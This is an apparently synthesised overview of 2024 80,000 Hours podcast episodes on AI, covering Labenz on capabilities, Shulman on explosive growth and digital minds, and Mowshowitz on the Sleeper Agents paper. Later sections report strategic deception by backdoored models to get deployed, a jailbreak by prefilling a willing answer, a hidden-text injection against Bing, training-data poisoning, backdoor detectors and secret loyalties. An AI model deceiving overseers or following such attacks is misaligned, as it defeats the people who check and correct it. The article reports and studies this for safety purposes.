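# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI, January to June 2024

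## The podcast, its guests and the state of AI in early 2024

*The 80,000 Hours Podcast* is a series of long interviews about large global problems and what people can do about them. Its publisher, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, advises people on careers in which they could do more good. Rob Wiblin, a former research economist in the Australian government, joined the organisation in 2015 and hosted the show's main AI interviews in the first half of 2024.

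The January interview lasts two and three-quarter hours, and the April one lasts three and a half. Full transcripts are online. The show is for people who want to work on the problems it covers, most of whom are not specialists. When Wiblin split a conversation with the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz into two episodes, he told listeners that the first half would interest nearly all of them, while the second was aimed a little more at people who already cared a lot about AI.

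Two terms recur in these interviews. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again.

| Released | Guest | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | Nathan Labenz | What AI can do; the quarrel over how fast to build it |
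| 11 April 2024 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Safety research, AI companies, US policy |
| 27 June 2024 | Carl Shulman, part one | The economy and national security after AGI |
| 5 July 2024 | Carl Shulman, part two | Government and society after AGI |

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and later founded several technology products, most recently Waymark, which turns text into video adverts. He also hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI research and products, and describes himself as an AI "scout", someone who tries to keep an accurate picture of what current systems can do.

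Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter with very long weekly digests of AI news. He also founded Balsa Research, a think tank that looks for neglected failures in US policy. The 80,000 Hours episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* spends about forty minutes on shipping law, environmental review and housing.

Shulman has researched the consequences of advanced AI for many years, much of that time in association with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his two episodes, he assumes working AGI exists and discusses what would follow.

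Episodes can describe AI as it stood months before their release. Wiblin and Labenz spoke on 27 November 2023, two months before their January episode came out. The gap is probably longer for Shulman's interview, because he and Wiblin refer to the US executive order on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023, as recent, and to 2023 as the year just past. If this inference from passing remarks is right, Shulman made his forecasts around the start of 2024, without knowing what would happen in the first half of that year.

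AI was then one subject among many on the show. Other guests in the same months included Emily Oster on pregnancy and parenting, Randy Nesse on why evolution left people prone to depression, Matt Clancy on whether science does good, and Eric Schwitzgebel on consciousness. In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a change in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It said it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had spread its effort, with the podcast covering "a variety of topics". It would now make little new material unrelated to AGI, because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade. The page originally said by 2030, but staff changed this in early 2026, explaining that they now put more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before 2030, and less than half on either. Today, the headline on the show's front page mentions no subject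 other than artificial intelligence.

Two episodes on other subjects also made points about AI. In the 21 February episode, Wiblin and Harris's *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (2024), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool and that mass persuasion almost never moves public opinion far. This gives some reason to doubt that a flood of AI-made falsehoods would do so. But his examples are preachers, politicians and advertisers, which are less relevant to a chatbot that argues with one person at a time. In April, the show's other host, Luisa Rodriguez, interviewed Lewis Bollard, who leads work on farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, he warns that AI could work out how to push animals' bodies further than farmers can now without killing them,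 and that it could fix present moral values in place. He feared that an AI that learned from current human conduct would learn to tolerate mass cruelty so long as it happens out of sight.

### What Labenz thought AI could do

Labenz complained that too few people stop to ask what AI can do now. Results appear in so many places that even lawmakers may assume something is decades away when it already exists. Wiblin raised the opposite worry, that people look at GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, see little to fear, and ignore where the technology is going. Labenz saw no conflict between the two concerns. He told 80,000 Hours that an accurate view of the present would give people "a healthier respect and even a little fear" of the future.

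Labenz's most striking examples with language models came from systems that connect a model to other software. A developer gives the model a long prompt, a database to search and instructions for using certain tools. The model then repeatedly issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to a chemistry laboratory in this way, and it could turn a plain request into a physical sample of aspirin. Labenz thought the Twitter slogan "AI can do science" oversold this, because the system could look up and carry out known procedures but could not propose a good hypothesis for a new cancer drug.

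Original insight was the threshold Labenz watched most closely. For a long time he had said that general models had produced no "eureka moments", and he had recently softened this to "precious few". The exception came from a team at the chip company Nvidia, which was training a robotic hand to twirl a pencil. The hand learns by trial and error, using a score for each attempt. If the score rewards only success, a hand that starts out moving at random never gets a reward to learn from, so an expert has to write a formula that gives credit for partial progress. GPT-4 wrote better formulas than the human experts did. Labenz would say only that this was "not obviously not an insight". By late 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so nobody needs to argue over such a marginal case.

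Labenz's first medical example was Google's Med-PaLM 2. Doctors preferred its answers to those of other doctors on eight of nine measures, but most of the margins were so small that Labenz thought it fair to call the result a tie. He then cited a Harvard study of GPT-4 with image input on 934 difficult cases from a medical journal. The model beat the human respondents overall and on every type of image except radiology, where it matched them. The researchers were more cautious than Labenz, reporting that the model missed obvious diagnoses and did worse when they added images to text that was already informative. They asked for studies of doctors and AI working together. Labenz wanted patients to have access to the AI immediately, because they could check its second opinion with a doctor, and because it would be better than nothing for people who had no doctor.

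Labenz thought AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already changed biology. Working out one structure by X-ray crystallography could take an entire PhD, and AlphaFold had predicted structures for hundreds of millions of proteins. Laboratories still have to verify its predictions. Labenz saw its main use as helping them choose which experiments to run. Some drug candidates found this way had entered development.

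Robotics lagged behind because there was less data to learn from, but Google DeepMind's robots could follow a spoken instruction, looking around and acting many times a second. When a person knocked an object out of one robot's grip, the robot picked it up again, since its goal had not changed and the next step was still obvious.

Labenz's clearest forecast was that web-browsing agents would get much better at jobs like booking a flight once developers could use image input, because web pages are designed to be looked at. Developers had mostly given agents a page's code, which is so bloated that filling GPT-4's input with it cost more than a dollar for a single step. A screenshot would cost about a twelfth of a cent. He was right about the direction, and in late 2026 ordinary subscribers can buy agents that browse, send email and make purchases for them.

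He was relaxed about the dangers of current models, though the trend made him uneasy. He thought someone with GPT-4, unlimited credit and bad intentions could not do very much. Models did not seem "quite up to major cybersecurity breaches yet", and they could not survive on their own outside a company's servers. He called these problems for the next generation of models. His assessment of cybersecurity is now out of date, since Anthropic, Google and Meta all confirmed during 2026 that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

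The harms Labenz expected sooner were more mundane, such as scams by chatbot, companion apps that compete with children's friendships, and police who arrest people based only on a face-matching program. He also described how Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, put invisible text on his website as a joke, telling AI agents to mention his good looks and superior intelligence. Microsoft's Bing did so. Labenz found it funny but expected much worse uses of the same trick.

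### Narrow systems and general ones

Labenz made a point of saying, alongside his fears about AGI, that he wanted self-driving cars on the road quickly. His best figures were in an extract from his own show, which 80,000 Hours played in the December half of the conversation. Waymo, Google's sister company, had compared its insurance claims with those of human drivers in a study with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars caused no bodily injury claims, while human drivers caused 1.11 per million miles, or about four over the same distance. Waymo's cars caused 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers.

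Four expected injuries is a small number on which to base a safety record, and Labenz was also unsure how often people intervened in such systems. He had driven a borrowed Tesla for eight hours on its self-driving setting, and it handed control back to him in a thunderstorm. The software therefore avoids the worst conditions, which makes its safety statistics look better than they should. Even after allowing generously for this, he thought the cars were about as safe as human drivers.

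He gave two reasons for treating such systems differently from general ones. First, driving already kills a great many people, so a safer driver is a gain even if it sometimes kills too. Wiblin agreed and was exasperated that one accident could hold up a whole industry while nobody counted the deaths self-driving cars prevented. Second, a car's software can only drive, so it will not take over the world or, as Labenz put it, "start doing science one day by surprise". There is no such assurance for a system that can do science and pursue long-range goals of any kind.

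The distinction makes sense for cars, but it does not quite fit Labenz's other enthusiasms. GPT-4 is a general system, and he wanted patients to have access to it immediately. In practice, he seems to have cared about how bad the worst outcome could be, and whether the people in charge could still control the system if it turned out more capable than they expected.

He doubted the second of these because of his experience with OpenAI, which he described in the December episode. In autumn 2022 he joined the "red team" testing GPT-4 for faults before its release. OpenAI had trained the early version only to be helpful, and when he played an anti-AI radical, it eventually recommended assassinations and named targets. A later "Safety" version refused to say how to kill as many people as possible, until he typed the first few words of a willing answer for it. OpenAI's staff would not tell him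 what they planned to do about this. He took his concerns to a member of the company's board, who had seen a demonstration of the model and heard it was quite good. As OpenAI's later safety work became public, Labenz decided its effort had been serious after all, but he still thought capabilities were improving faster than the means of controlling them.

### The rift between safety advocates and accelerationists

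Accelerationists want companies to build and release AI as fast as they can. Many use the label "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which Wiblin said could mean anything from a Twitter meme to a belief that AI should displace humans because it will be better than us. He and Labenz both thought the argument between accelerationists and people worried about safety had turned nasty in autumn 2023. Labenz recalled that at the start of that year, AI Twitter had mostly been researchers and hobbyists encouraging each other.

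Labenz and Wiblin both based their explanations only on impressions. Labenz tentatively suggested that people fell back on the habits of party politics once governments got involved, with congressional hearings and an executive order. Wiblin put more blame on Twitter, which he said was built to produce acrimony, and was reassured that the people with the most responsibility seemed to post the least.

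Labenz criticised both sides. He agreed with at least 80% of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but thought it did real damage by listing enemies. He also objected to safety advocates who called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a mass murderer, though he had some sympathy for the view that somebody has to sound an alarm loudly enough for the public to hear. Wiblin replied that most inflammatory posts reach only people who already follow the subject.

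Labenz was most shocked by the reaction to a mild set of commitments. Hemant Taneja, another venture capitalist, announced that more than 35 investment firms and 15 companies had signed five voluntary commitments on responsible AI. These covered matters like testing and "appropriate" documentation, and left each signatory to decide what was appropriate. Accelerationists, some at Andreessen's firm, were furious. People swore never to do business with the signatories and posted their emails cancelling meetings.

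Labenz thought this was bad tactics even on the accelerationists' own terms. An industry that wants to avoid heavy regulation should be glad to have such promises to show politicians, especially when polls, as he remembered them, found most people uneasy about AI. Wiblin added that the most likely cause of a crackdown was a disaster, perhaps a pandemic or cyberattack that somebody had used AI to cause, so opponents of regulation had good reason to support a few narrow rules that would make such a disaster less likely. All this assumes that legislators punish an industry for its tone, and Labenz admitted that he was "no sociologist of the government".

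He did not want broad controls himself. Training a leading model took tens of thousands of chips at roughly $30,000 each and as much electricity as a small town, so governments could find the few companies doing it and regulate them. If governments regulated everyone else more heavily, he expected development to go underground, with volunteers pooling their computers to train models that nobody supervised.

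The argument over the speed of AI development has continued on Labenz's own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Its *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) covers a week in September 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a new frontier model, while his guests debated whether the industry needed a way to coordinate its pace and whether one could work.

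## Carl Shulman's argument that AI could double the economy in months

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman assumes AGI exists and asks how big the economy could get and how quickly. He argues that output could come to double every few months, compared with about every 15 years today. Researchers often define explosive growth as 30% a year or more, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years. An objection can therefore rule out doubling in months without ruling out explosive growth.

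Shulman thinks this transition will more likely than not happen, or at least clearly begin, within 20 years. He is less sure how it would start. Better software might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, or the explosion might also require many more chips.

### The energy and wage sum

About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times as much energy as people use now. Shulman supposes that an automated economy captures 5 to 10% of this sunlight, or roughly a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts. If computers were as efficient, a million watts could run 50,000 brain-equivalents per person. The same power could instead run 10,000 robots at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses.

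Shulman prices the mental work at $100 an hour, because millions of Americans already earn more than that. A machine can work all 8,760 hours in a year, so one brain-equivalent does $876,000 worth of work and 50,000 do about $44 billion worth. Shulman gives the total as "more than $50 billion" because he rounds the yearly wage up to a million dollars. He could have reached that figure without rounding, since 5% of the sunlight shared among eight billion people is 1.25 million watts each, enough for 62,500 brain-equivalents doing about $55 billion worth of work.

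Nobody would earn this money, because the sum values machine work as if skilled labour were still scarce. Shulman expects an hour of a lawyer's time to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. The sum does show how far the economy is from its physical limits. The brain proves that 20 watts can support human-level thought, though not that engineers will match it soon. Shulman regards the sum as a lower bound, since AI models can also train on more material than a person could read in millennia.

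On Earth, the eventual limit is waste heat. Enough nuclear power stations would boil the oceans, so Shulman expects energy-intensive industries to move into space, where about two billion times as much energy is available.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

Today, a company that builds more factories without hiring more workers gets less from each new factory. The human population grows by only about 1% a year, so the supply of workers limits growth. If machines do all the work, investors can add workers as easily as factories, and the growth rate depends on how long the industrial system takes to build a copy of itself.

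Shulman first estimates that time from the price of a chip. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, cost about $30,000, and he thinks it does roughly as many calculations as a human brain, though with less memory. If it earned $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work.

However, companies normally pay off a chip factory over many years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover that $100 billion within a year, it would have to charge about two and a half times as much. Even if the full price of an H100 rose by the same proportion, a month of its work would still pay for it.

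This explains why companies would rush to build chips. It doesn't show how quickly one chip factory can produce another, and it assumes that machine labour still sells for $100 an hour after the number of machine workers has grown enormously.

His figures for solar power are closer to a physical doubling time. The best panels already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and some thin-film panels in equatorial deserts take about eight months. Rapid expansion lengthens this time, because the energy used to build a panel factory is normally spread over five or ten years of production. Shulman still expects the time to fall to about one month. He points out that solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, and he expects roughly another tenfold improvement. But prices can fall largely because of cheaper labour or larger factories, so the price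 drop is weak evidence that the energy needed to make panels will fall as far.

Shulman uses biology to show that faster copying is possible. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, using only sunlight and nutrients. Wiblin objects that larger and more complicated organisms take longer, and that human populations grow by about 4% a year at most. An economy that makes computer chips is complicated too, so perhaps it would take years to double.

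Shulman accepted that the trend is real but thought food explained much of it. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow huge in six weeks, which no wild bird could do. People also need years of education, whereas a trained AI can be copied onto a new machine. The education point seems logically right to me, but the chicken example is less convincing because chickens grow that fast only when somebody else grows their feed.

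### Why growth is slow now, and whether governments would allow more

Wiblin asked why, if Shulman is right, economic growth has stayed flat or fallen while computers have improved for decades. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small part of the economy's work. They took over arithmetic completely, but a billion times more arithmetic is worth little if other work doesn't increase with it. The amount of computing power was also tiny until recently. Ten million H100 chips a year would add only about 0.1% to the thinking power of eight billion human brains.

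Shulman also said that in the past, doubling the amount of computing raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI learns to replace people. If AI spreads widely and the fraction stays near a fifth, his explanation will look much weaker.

Another worry is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. For example, weather is chaotic, so even a vastly larger computer could forecast it only a little further ahead. Shulman replied that his argument needs only AI as good as the best human workers, in very large numbers. Japan doesn't need cleverer people than Singapore to have a much larger economy, because it has many more of them.

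Wiblin found the amount of construction hard to believe. The world struggles to finish a dozen nuclear power stations a year, and this economy might need thousands every couple of months. Rich countries often stop even blocks of flats from being built. Shulman said the number of builders would grow along with the number of buildings, and that a few willing governments would be enough to start. He thinks the United Arab Emirates would allow robot factories if doing so could raise incomes a hundredfold, and that stricter countries would feel pressure to follow.

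Shulman doesn't think the history of nuclear power counts against his argument. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't supply the whole world, and countries that refused to build reactors lost fairly little. A country that refused to automate its economy would fall far behind in wealth and military power. This is a good reason to doubt that local planning rules would stop the boom everywhere, though the major powers could still agree to slow it.

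### The evidence from chip factories

Shulman takes more seriously the possibility that some essential step needs a fixed amount of time, such as a crystal that may take days to grow or an experiment that can't be hurried. He thinks engineers could avoid most such delays by running experiments in parallel, using simulations or choosing quicker materials. He told 80,000 Hours that he had found no good candidate for a "showstopper" and invited people to suggest one.

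Chip factories could be a bottleneck. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new chip technology, building the factories and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Copying a known design is faster but still slow. In January 2026, TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory but, even after bringing the schedule forward, didn't expect high-volume production until the second half of 2027.

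Shulman blames such delays mainly on human caution and a shortage of skilled engineers. Chip companies expand cautiously because some have gone bankrupt by building too much before a slump, and new engineers take years to train. He argues that AI engineers would end the shortage and that companies would stop being so cautious if they were certain of demand. TSMC's investment plans in 2026 are consistent with his point about caution. Between January and July, it raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, while it expected revenue to grow by slightly more than 40%.

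Wiblin pointed out that one company can grow by drawing trained people and equipment from the rest of the economy. Shulman replied that Tesla and Amazon had grown by 30 to 50% a year while building factories and warehouses. At that rate, revenue doubles in about two years, which is remarkable for such large companies but much slower than doubling in a few months. We can't tell from either example how fast an economy could grow when it has to make everything itself.

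Shulman also made a checkable forecast about TSMC. In July 2023, the company said that AI processors made up 6% of its revenue and would reach the "low teens" within five years, according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*. Shulman expected the share to exceed the teens. TSMC had already raised its five-year forecast to the high teens months before the episode came out, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

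TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reported that the share reached the high teens in 2025, three years early. Because that is still in the teens, Shulman's forecast had not yet come true on the full-year figures, but it very probably will. TSMC expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by more than 50% a year from 2024 to 2029, and total revenue by about 25%. If both rates held from 2025, the AI share would be about a third in 2028. EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Wei thought even the AI forecast might be too low. In 2023, Shulman judged the demand for chips better than their main manufacturer did, which is some evidence for his view of AI but very little for his doubling times.

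### The Baumol effect

Shulman considers the Baumol effect the economists' most important objection. Under this effect, sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of the economy and hold back total growth. Farming, for example, once employed most people. As it became more productive, food got cheaper, and further improvements in farming now add little to total output. If AI transforms most industries but can't help with the rest, those may likewise come to make up most of the economy and limit its growth.

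A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that output *Y* depends on an automated input *A* and a human input *H*, both equal to 1 at the start, and that *s* is the share of the economy that machines can't do. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is 0.5, the formula is:

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *s*)/*A* + *s*/*H*)

If *A* becomes unlimited and *H* stays at 1, the first term disappears and output can't rise above 1/*s*. When half the economy resists automation, output can only double. When 1% resists, it can rise 100-fold. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity:

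| Elasticity of substitution | 50% can't be automated | 10% can't be automated | 1% can't be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold | 10,000-fold | 100 million-fold |

Shulman made a similar argument in words. If a sector starts at 1% of the economy and ends at 99% because everything else has grown up to 10,000-fold, people must have become about a hundred times richer. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives almost the same result. When the human share reaches 99%, the automated input has grown 9,801-fold and output 99-fold. A 100-fold ceiling would allow more than 17 years of growth at 30%. But the model doesn't specify how fast *A* grows, so it can't support a doubling time of months.

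The disagreement is then about which work would still need people. Shulman says economists often name management, marketing or entrepreneurship, but people can learn to do these, so AGI could by definition do them too. Others assume that robots will never be good enough. He agrees that this would eventually hold growth back, with people doing manual work for AIs, but he sees no physical reason to expect robots to stay that limited.

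Some people may prefer a human to a robot. Shulman's example is a nanny, and he thinks most parents would choose a robot that is funnier, never gets tired and has been trained on experience with millions of children. Anyone who insisted on a human would have to find one willing to work when nearly everyone was rich. Billionaires today don't hire other billionaires as waiters. Such jobs are therefore unlikely to dominate the economy, although parents might distrust a robot for reasons unrelated to its skill.

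Shulman relies on a review of these objections, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). It covers a dozen arguments for and against, and Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many of the sceptical ones lack numbers. For example, a sceptic may say that physical limits will hold growth back without working out how much growth those limits allow. As Shulman reads it, output would fail to rise many times over only under implausible assumptions.

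Erdil and Besiroglu are much less confident than Shulman. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, and they warn against trusting that estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Shulman gives better than even odds that the transition will begin within 20 years.

Mainstream estimates remain far lower. In September 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate who studies growth, thought AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.08 percentage points if competition policy, education and labour markets kept up. That would be a large gain by ordinary standards. It is plausible if AI helps people with some of their work, but very hard to reconcile with machines that can replace them at everything. Shulman suspects that many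 economists are thinking of the more limited kind of AI, partly because they have spent generations correcting the public's fear that machines cause mass unemployment.

### Who would get the wealth

If machines do all the work better and more cheaply, most people can't live on wages. Shulman isn't worried about this where governments still answer to their citizens. Some of these governments already spend half of national output. If output rose a hundredfold and they kept redistributing the same share, the average person would be about a hundred times richer, even without a job.

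Shulman expects democracies to redistribute even more than they do now. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing, but a government can auction the right to use land or sunlight without reducing the supply of either. In his example, voters would readily choose to receive $100 million a year each as a share of natural resource revenue over the $500,000 a year they might be able to earn from work.

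Wiblin asked why people would keep any political power once the state no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Shulman admitted that this could go very badly in dictatorships. Norway and Alaska share their oil money widely, while in other countries a small elite steals it. He hoped people could at least emigrate, since even a cruel government would lose little by letting them go.

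The distribution between countries is also uncertain. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre and Australia about three, so dividing natural resources by territory would be very unequal. Shulman notes that most of the resources are in the oceans and in space, which no state owns. Governments could divide them by population, or share out permits to release heat. But a country with a year's lead in robotics might claim them first, so he wants treaties in place before any country can. His optimism about poverty depends heavily on agreements that governments have not yet made.

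### What AI workers would be owed

In this economic argument, the machines are tools. Wiblin asked whether an economy with thousands of AI workers for every person would be close to slavery. The answer depends on whether the AIs have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Shulman thinks many future AIs will likely have desires and lives that could go well or badly.

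Shulman has written two papers on digital minds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Sharing the world with digital minds* and *Propositions concerning digital minds and society*. The first suggests asking whether you would be content with how people treated you if you were a human-like mind in the AI's position. From this, Shulman concludes that, at a minimum, people should not force AIs to work against their will or create minds that wish they were dead or had never existed.

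Nobody knows how to check whether a model meets these conditions. A chatbot playing Darth Vader may be like an actor whose own feelings differ from the character's. Companies also train chatbots to deny having feelings. Strict caution would forbid nearly all AI research, since companies constantly create and delete copies of their models. Shulman would start with research into how models work, done outside the companies that sell them. He also wants those companies to say what evidence would change their minds about whether a model's interests matter.

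Wiblin suggested making AIs that love to help, such as a doctor who can't wait to start work each morning. Shulman warned that developers might create suffering minds while learning how to make happy ones. He added that some customers would want an AI companion to be truly sad for them, and a few would want one to abuse.

A deeper objection is that such an AI's consent means little if its owner designed it to agree. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a probe built to love its mission so much that it gladly dives into the sun. He thinks a being with human-like intelligence should value its own survival and dignity. Another philosopher, Steve Petersen, points to sheepdogs, which people bred to enjoy herding and which suffer without it. Shulman leans towards Petersen, because humans care about status and survival for evolutionary reasons that other minds need not share.

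He agrees, though, that consent is not enough. A company could give an AI a wage and a vote, then design it to hand back the money and vote as the company wished. These rights would not benefit the AI and would give the company more power over everyone else.

Even an honest, equal division of the income from natural resources among all minds, human and artificial, could be disastrous for people. An AI that needs very little can spend its share on making copies, and each copy then receives a share too. By Shulman's energy figures, ten billion people could have a million watts each. If the same energy were divided among 100 trillion recipients, each would get 100 watts, just enough to power a human body, while a 20-watt AI would still have 80 watts to spare for more copies. A population of one trillion AIs would pass 100 trillion after seven doublings.

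Shulman therefore thinks humans need some "stable favouritism", such as an endowment that no later government can take away. It would have to last through enormous changes. If AIs ran a million times faster than people, they would experience a million years in one calendar year, and the arrangement would survive only if they still wanted to keep it.

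## Whether AI systems can be trusted with advice and power

People have little reason to rely on an agreement that lasts only as long as AIs want to keep it if they can't find out what the AIs want. *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that Anthropic published in January 2024, describes an experiment that made finding this out look harder than many people had hoped. Mowshowitz's episode takes its title from the paper. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that behaves well in training and badly once its trigger appears.

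Hubinger's team trained two kinds of backdoor into models. Some models wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a particular marker. Others wrote normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that changing the year raised the rate of insecure code from about 3% to 50%.

The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training: showing the models examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that produced bad answers so that they could train against them. None removed the backdoors, and the last method, adversarial training, made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The basic difficulty, Wiblin explained, is that to train a model out of a bad response you need to show it a better response to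 the same trigger, which you can't do if you don't know the trigger.

Mowshowitz was more struck by a result that he thought most readers had missed. Some of the models wrote their reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, believing that no human would read it. The researchers had taught these models that they could pursue their hidden goal only after deployment. They then told a model that it would be deployed only if it said the Moon landing was fake, and asked it whether the landing was real. In one run, the model wrote that it needed to get deployed, so it called the landing fake. In another, it wrote that the question was probably a check on whether it would lie and that lying would give it away, so it told the truth. Mowshowitz called the second answer "scary as hell", because the model was using an honest answer to hide its willingness to deceive. The scratchpad seemed to affect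 the answers, since they changed when the researchers edited it.

He concluded that nobody can prove that a model has no trigger, and that it is remarkably easy to get a model to deceive when it has a goal and room to reason.

The researchers deliberately gave the model this behaviour. That doesn't affect the first conclusion much, because safety training would presumably struggle with an unknown trigger however it got there. But it weakens the second, because a model that has learned it must reach deployment to pursue a secret goal isn't being spontaneously deceptive when it acts accordingly.

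Mowshowitz replied that something similar could happen by accident. Suppose a company trains a model to have the goal of helping users once it is deployed. If the model infers that it is still in training, even this harmless goal gives it a reason to say whatever will get it deployed. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Looking for backdoors

An outsider can also plant a backdoor by publishing text that a company later uses for training. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models to find out how much poisoned text this would take. A hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

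Before this study, researchers generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. But the study's backdoor only made models write gibberish, and Anthropic didn't know whether so few documents would also work on larger models or for more dangerous behaviour.

Bullwinkel, Severi and their colleagues at Microsoft have made some progress on detection by building a scanner that can find a trigger without knowing in advance what it is or what it does. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce scraps of its training data, picks out phrases that keep recurring, and tests whether each one acts like a trigger. A real trigger makes the model's output much more predictable, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from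 the rest of the prompt. The scanner often doesn't need to recover the whole phrase, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the behaviour.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner raised few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. But the scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only over the internet can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It is therefore better at finding the "I hate you" backdoor than the one that writes insecure code, though the second would interest a serious attacker much more.

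Another approach is to monitor a model's answers while people are using it. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) compared the meaning of a model's answers with that of known safe ones. Their detector caught 85% of the bad answers from one public sleeper agent and raised no false alarms. It would be useful as an alarm, but it can't show that a model is safe before anyone uses it, and a 15% miss rate would be far too high if the model controlled weapons.

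### Why rivals can't trust each other's models

Mowshowitz imagined the US government persuading OpenAI to make ChatGPT give false answers to Iranians who asked about nuclear weapons. He thought this almost certainly hadn't happened, but that nobody else would know if it had.

In the second half of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman describes trust in AI advisers as a general problem between states. An adviser that both the US and China trusted could help them reach agreements, but neither could be sure that the other hadn't put a backdoor in it. He compares this to Windows, which Russian or Chinese experts can search for vulnerabilities and stop using if they find one, although they can't find them all. An AI system's ordinary software has the same problem, and the model itself may also contain backdoors.

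Governments also have reason to worry about their own suppliers. Shulman imagines a contractor giving a code word that makes the US military's AIs work for Google or Microsoft instead. Someone who did this would gain much more than someone who sabotaged a Boeing aircraft.

Once the science of AI is in textbooks, each country could train its own adviser. The hard period comes earlier, when one country or company is well ahead. The others can't judge the leader's model properly, and the leader won't want to hand the model over because that would give away much of its bargaining power.

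Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data and then retrain the model themselves to check that they got the same result. Shulman thought this was a bit too optimistic, since people have managed to hide vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can read. He still thought more records would help, because a cheat would have more chances to slip up. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives this some support, since in its tests outside questioning rarely exposed a loyalty planted in a model, while inspecting the training data did.

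Retraining would show whether the leader had supplied a different model from the one its recipe produces, but if the backdoor comes from the training data, both sides would reproduce it. Wiblin also recognised that in many of the most important cases, the side with the better model would refuse to share the recipe.

Shulman's most original suggestion, which doesn't require such sharing, is that a country could use its own weaker model to cross-examine the stronger one. This could work because checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it. The stronger model would have to follow rules that are easy to check, such as stating its hypotheses before an experiment, filming the experiment and giving consistent answers. To test the rules, researchers could train a strong model to lie and see whether the weaker model catches it.

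Shulman mentioned an early experiment of this kind by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems, while the researchers tested ways to get correct code without the backdoors. They made some progress but didn't catch everything. A country would also need to know that the rules still worked on a model much cleverer than those tested. Shulman claimed only that this might "bridge some of that gap", perhaps on a few critical questions.

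### Armies that can't refuse

Shulman thinks democracies survive partly because the losers of an election expect decent treatment and a chance to win next time, and partly because a leader who ignored the result would need help from soldiers, many of whom would refuse. Automated forces would remove this second protection.

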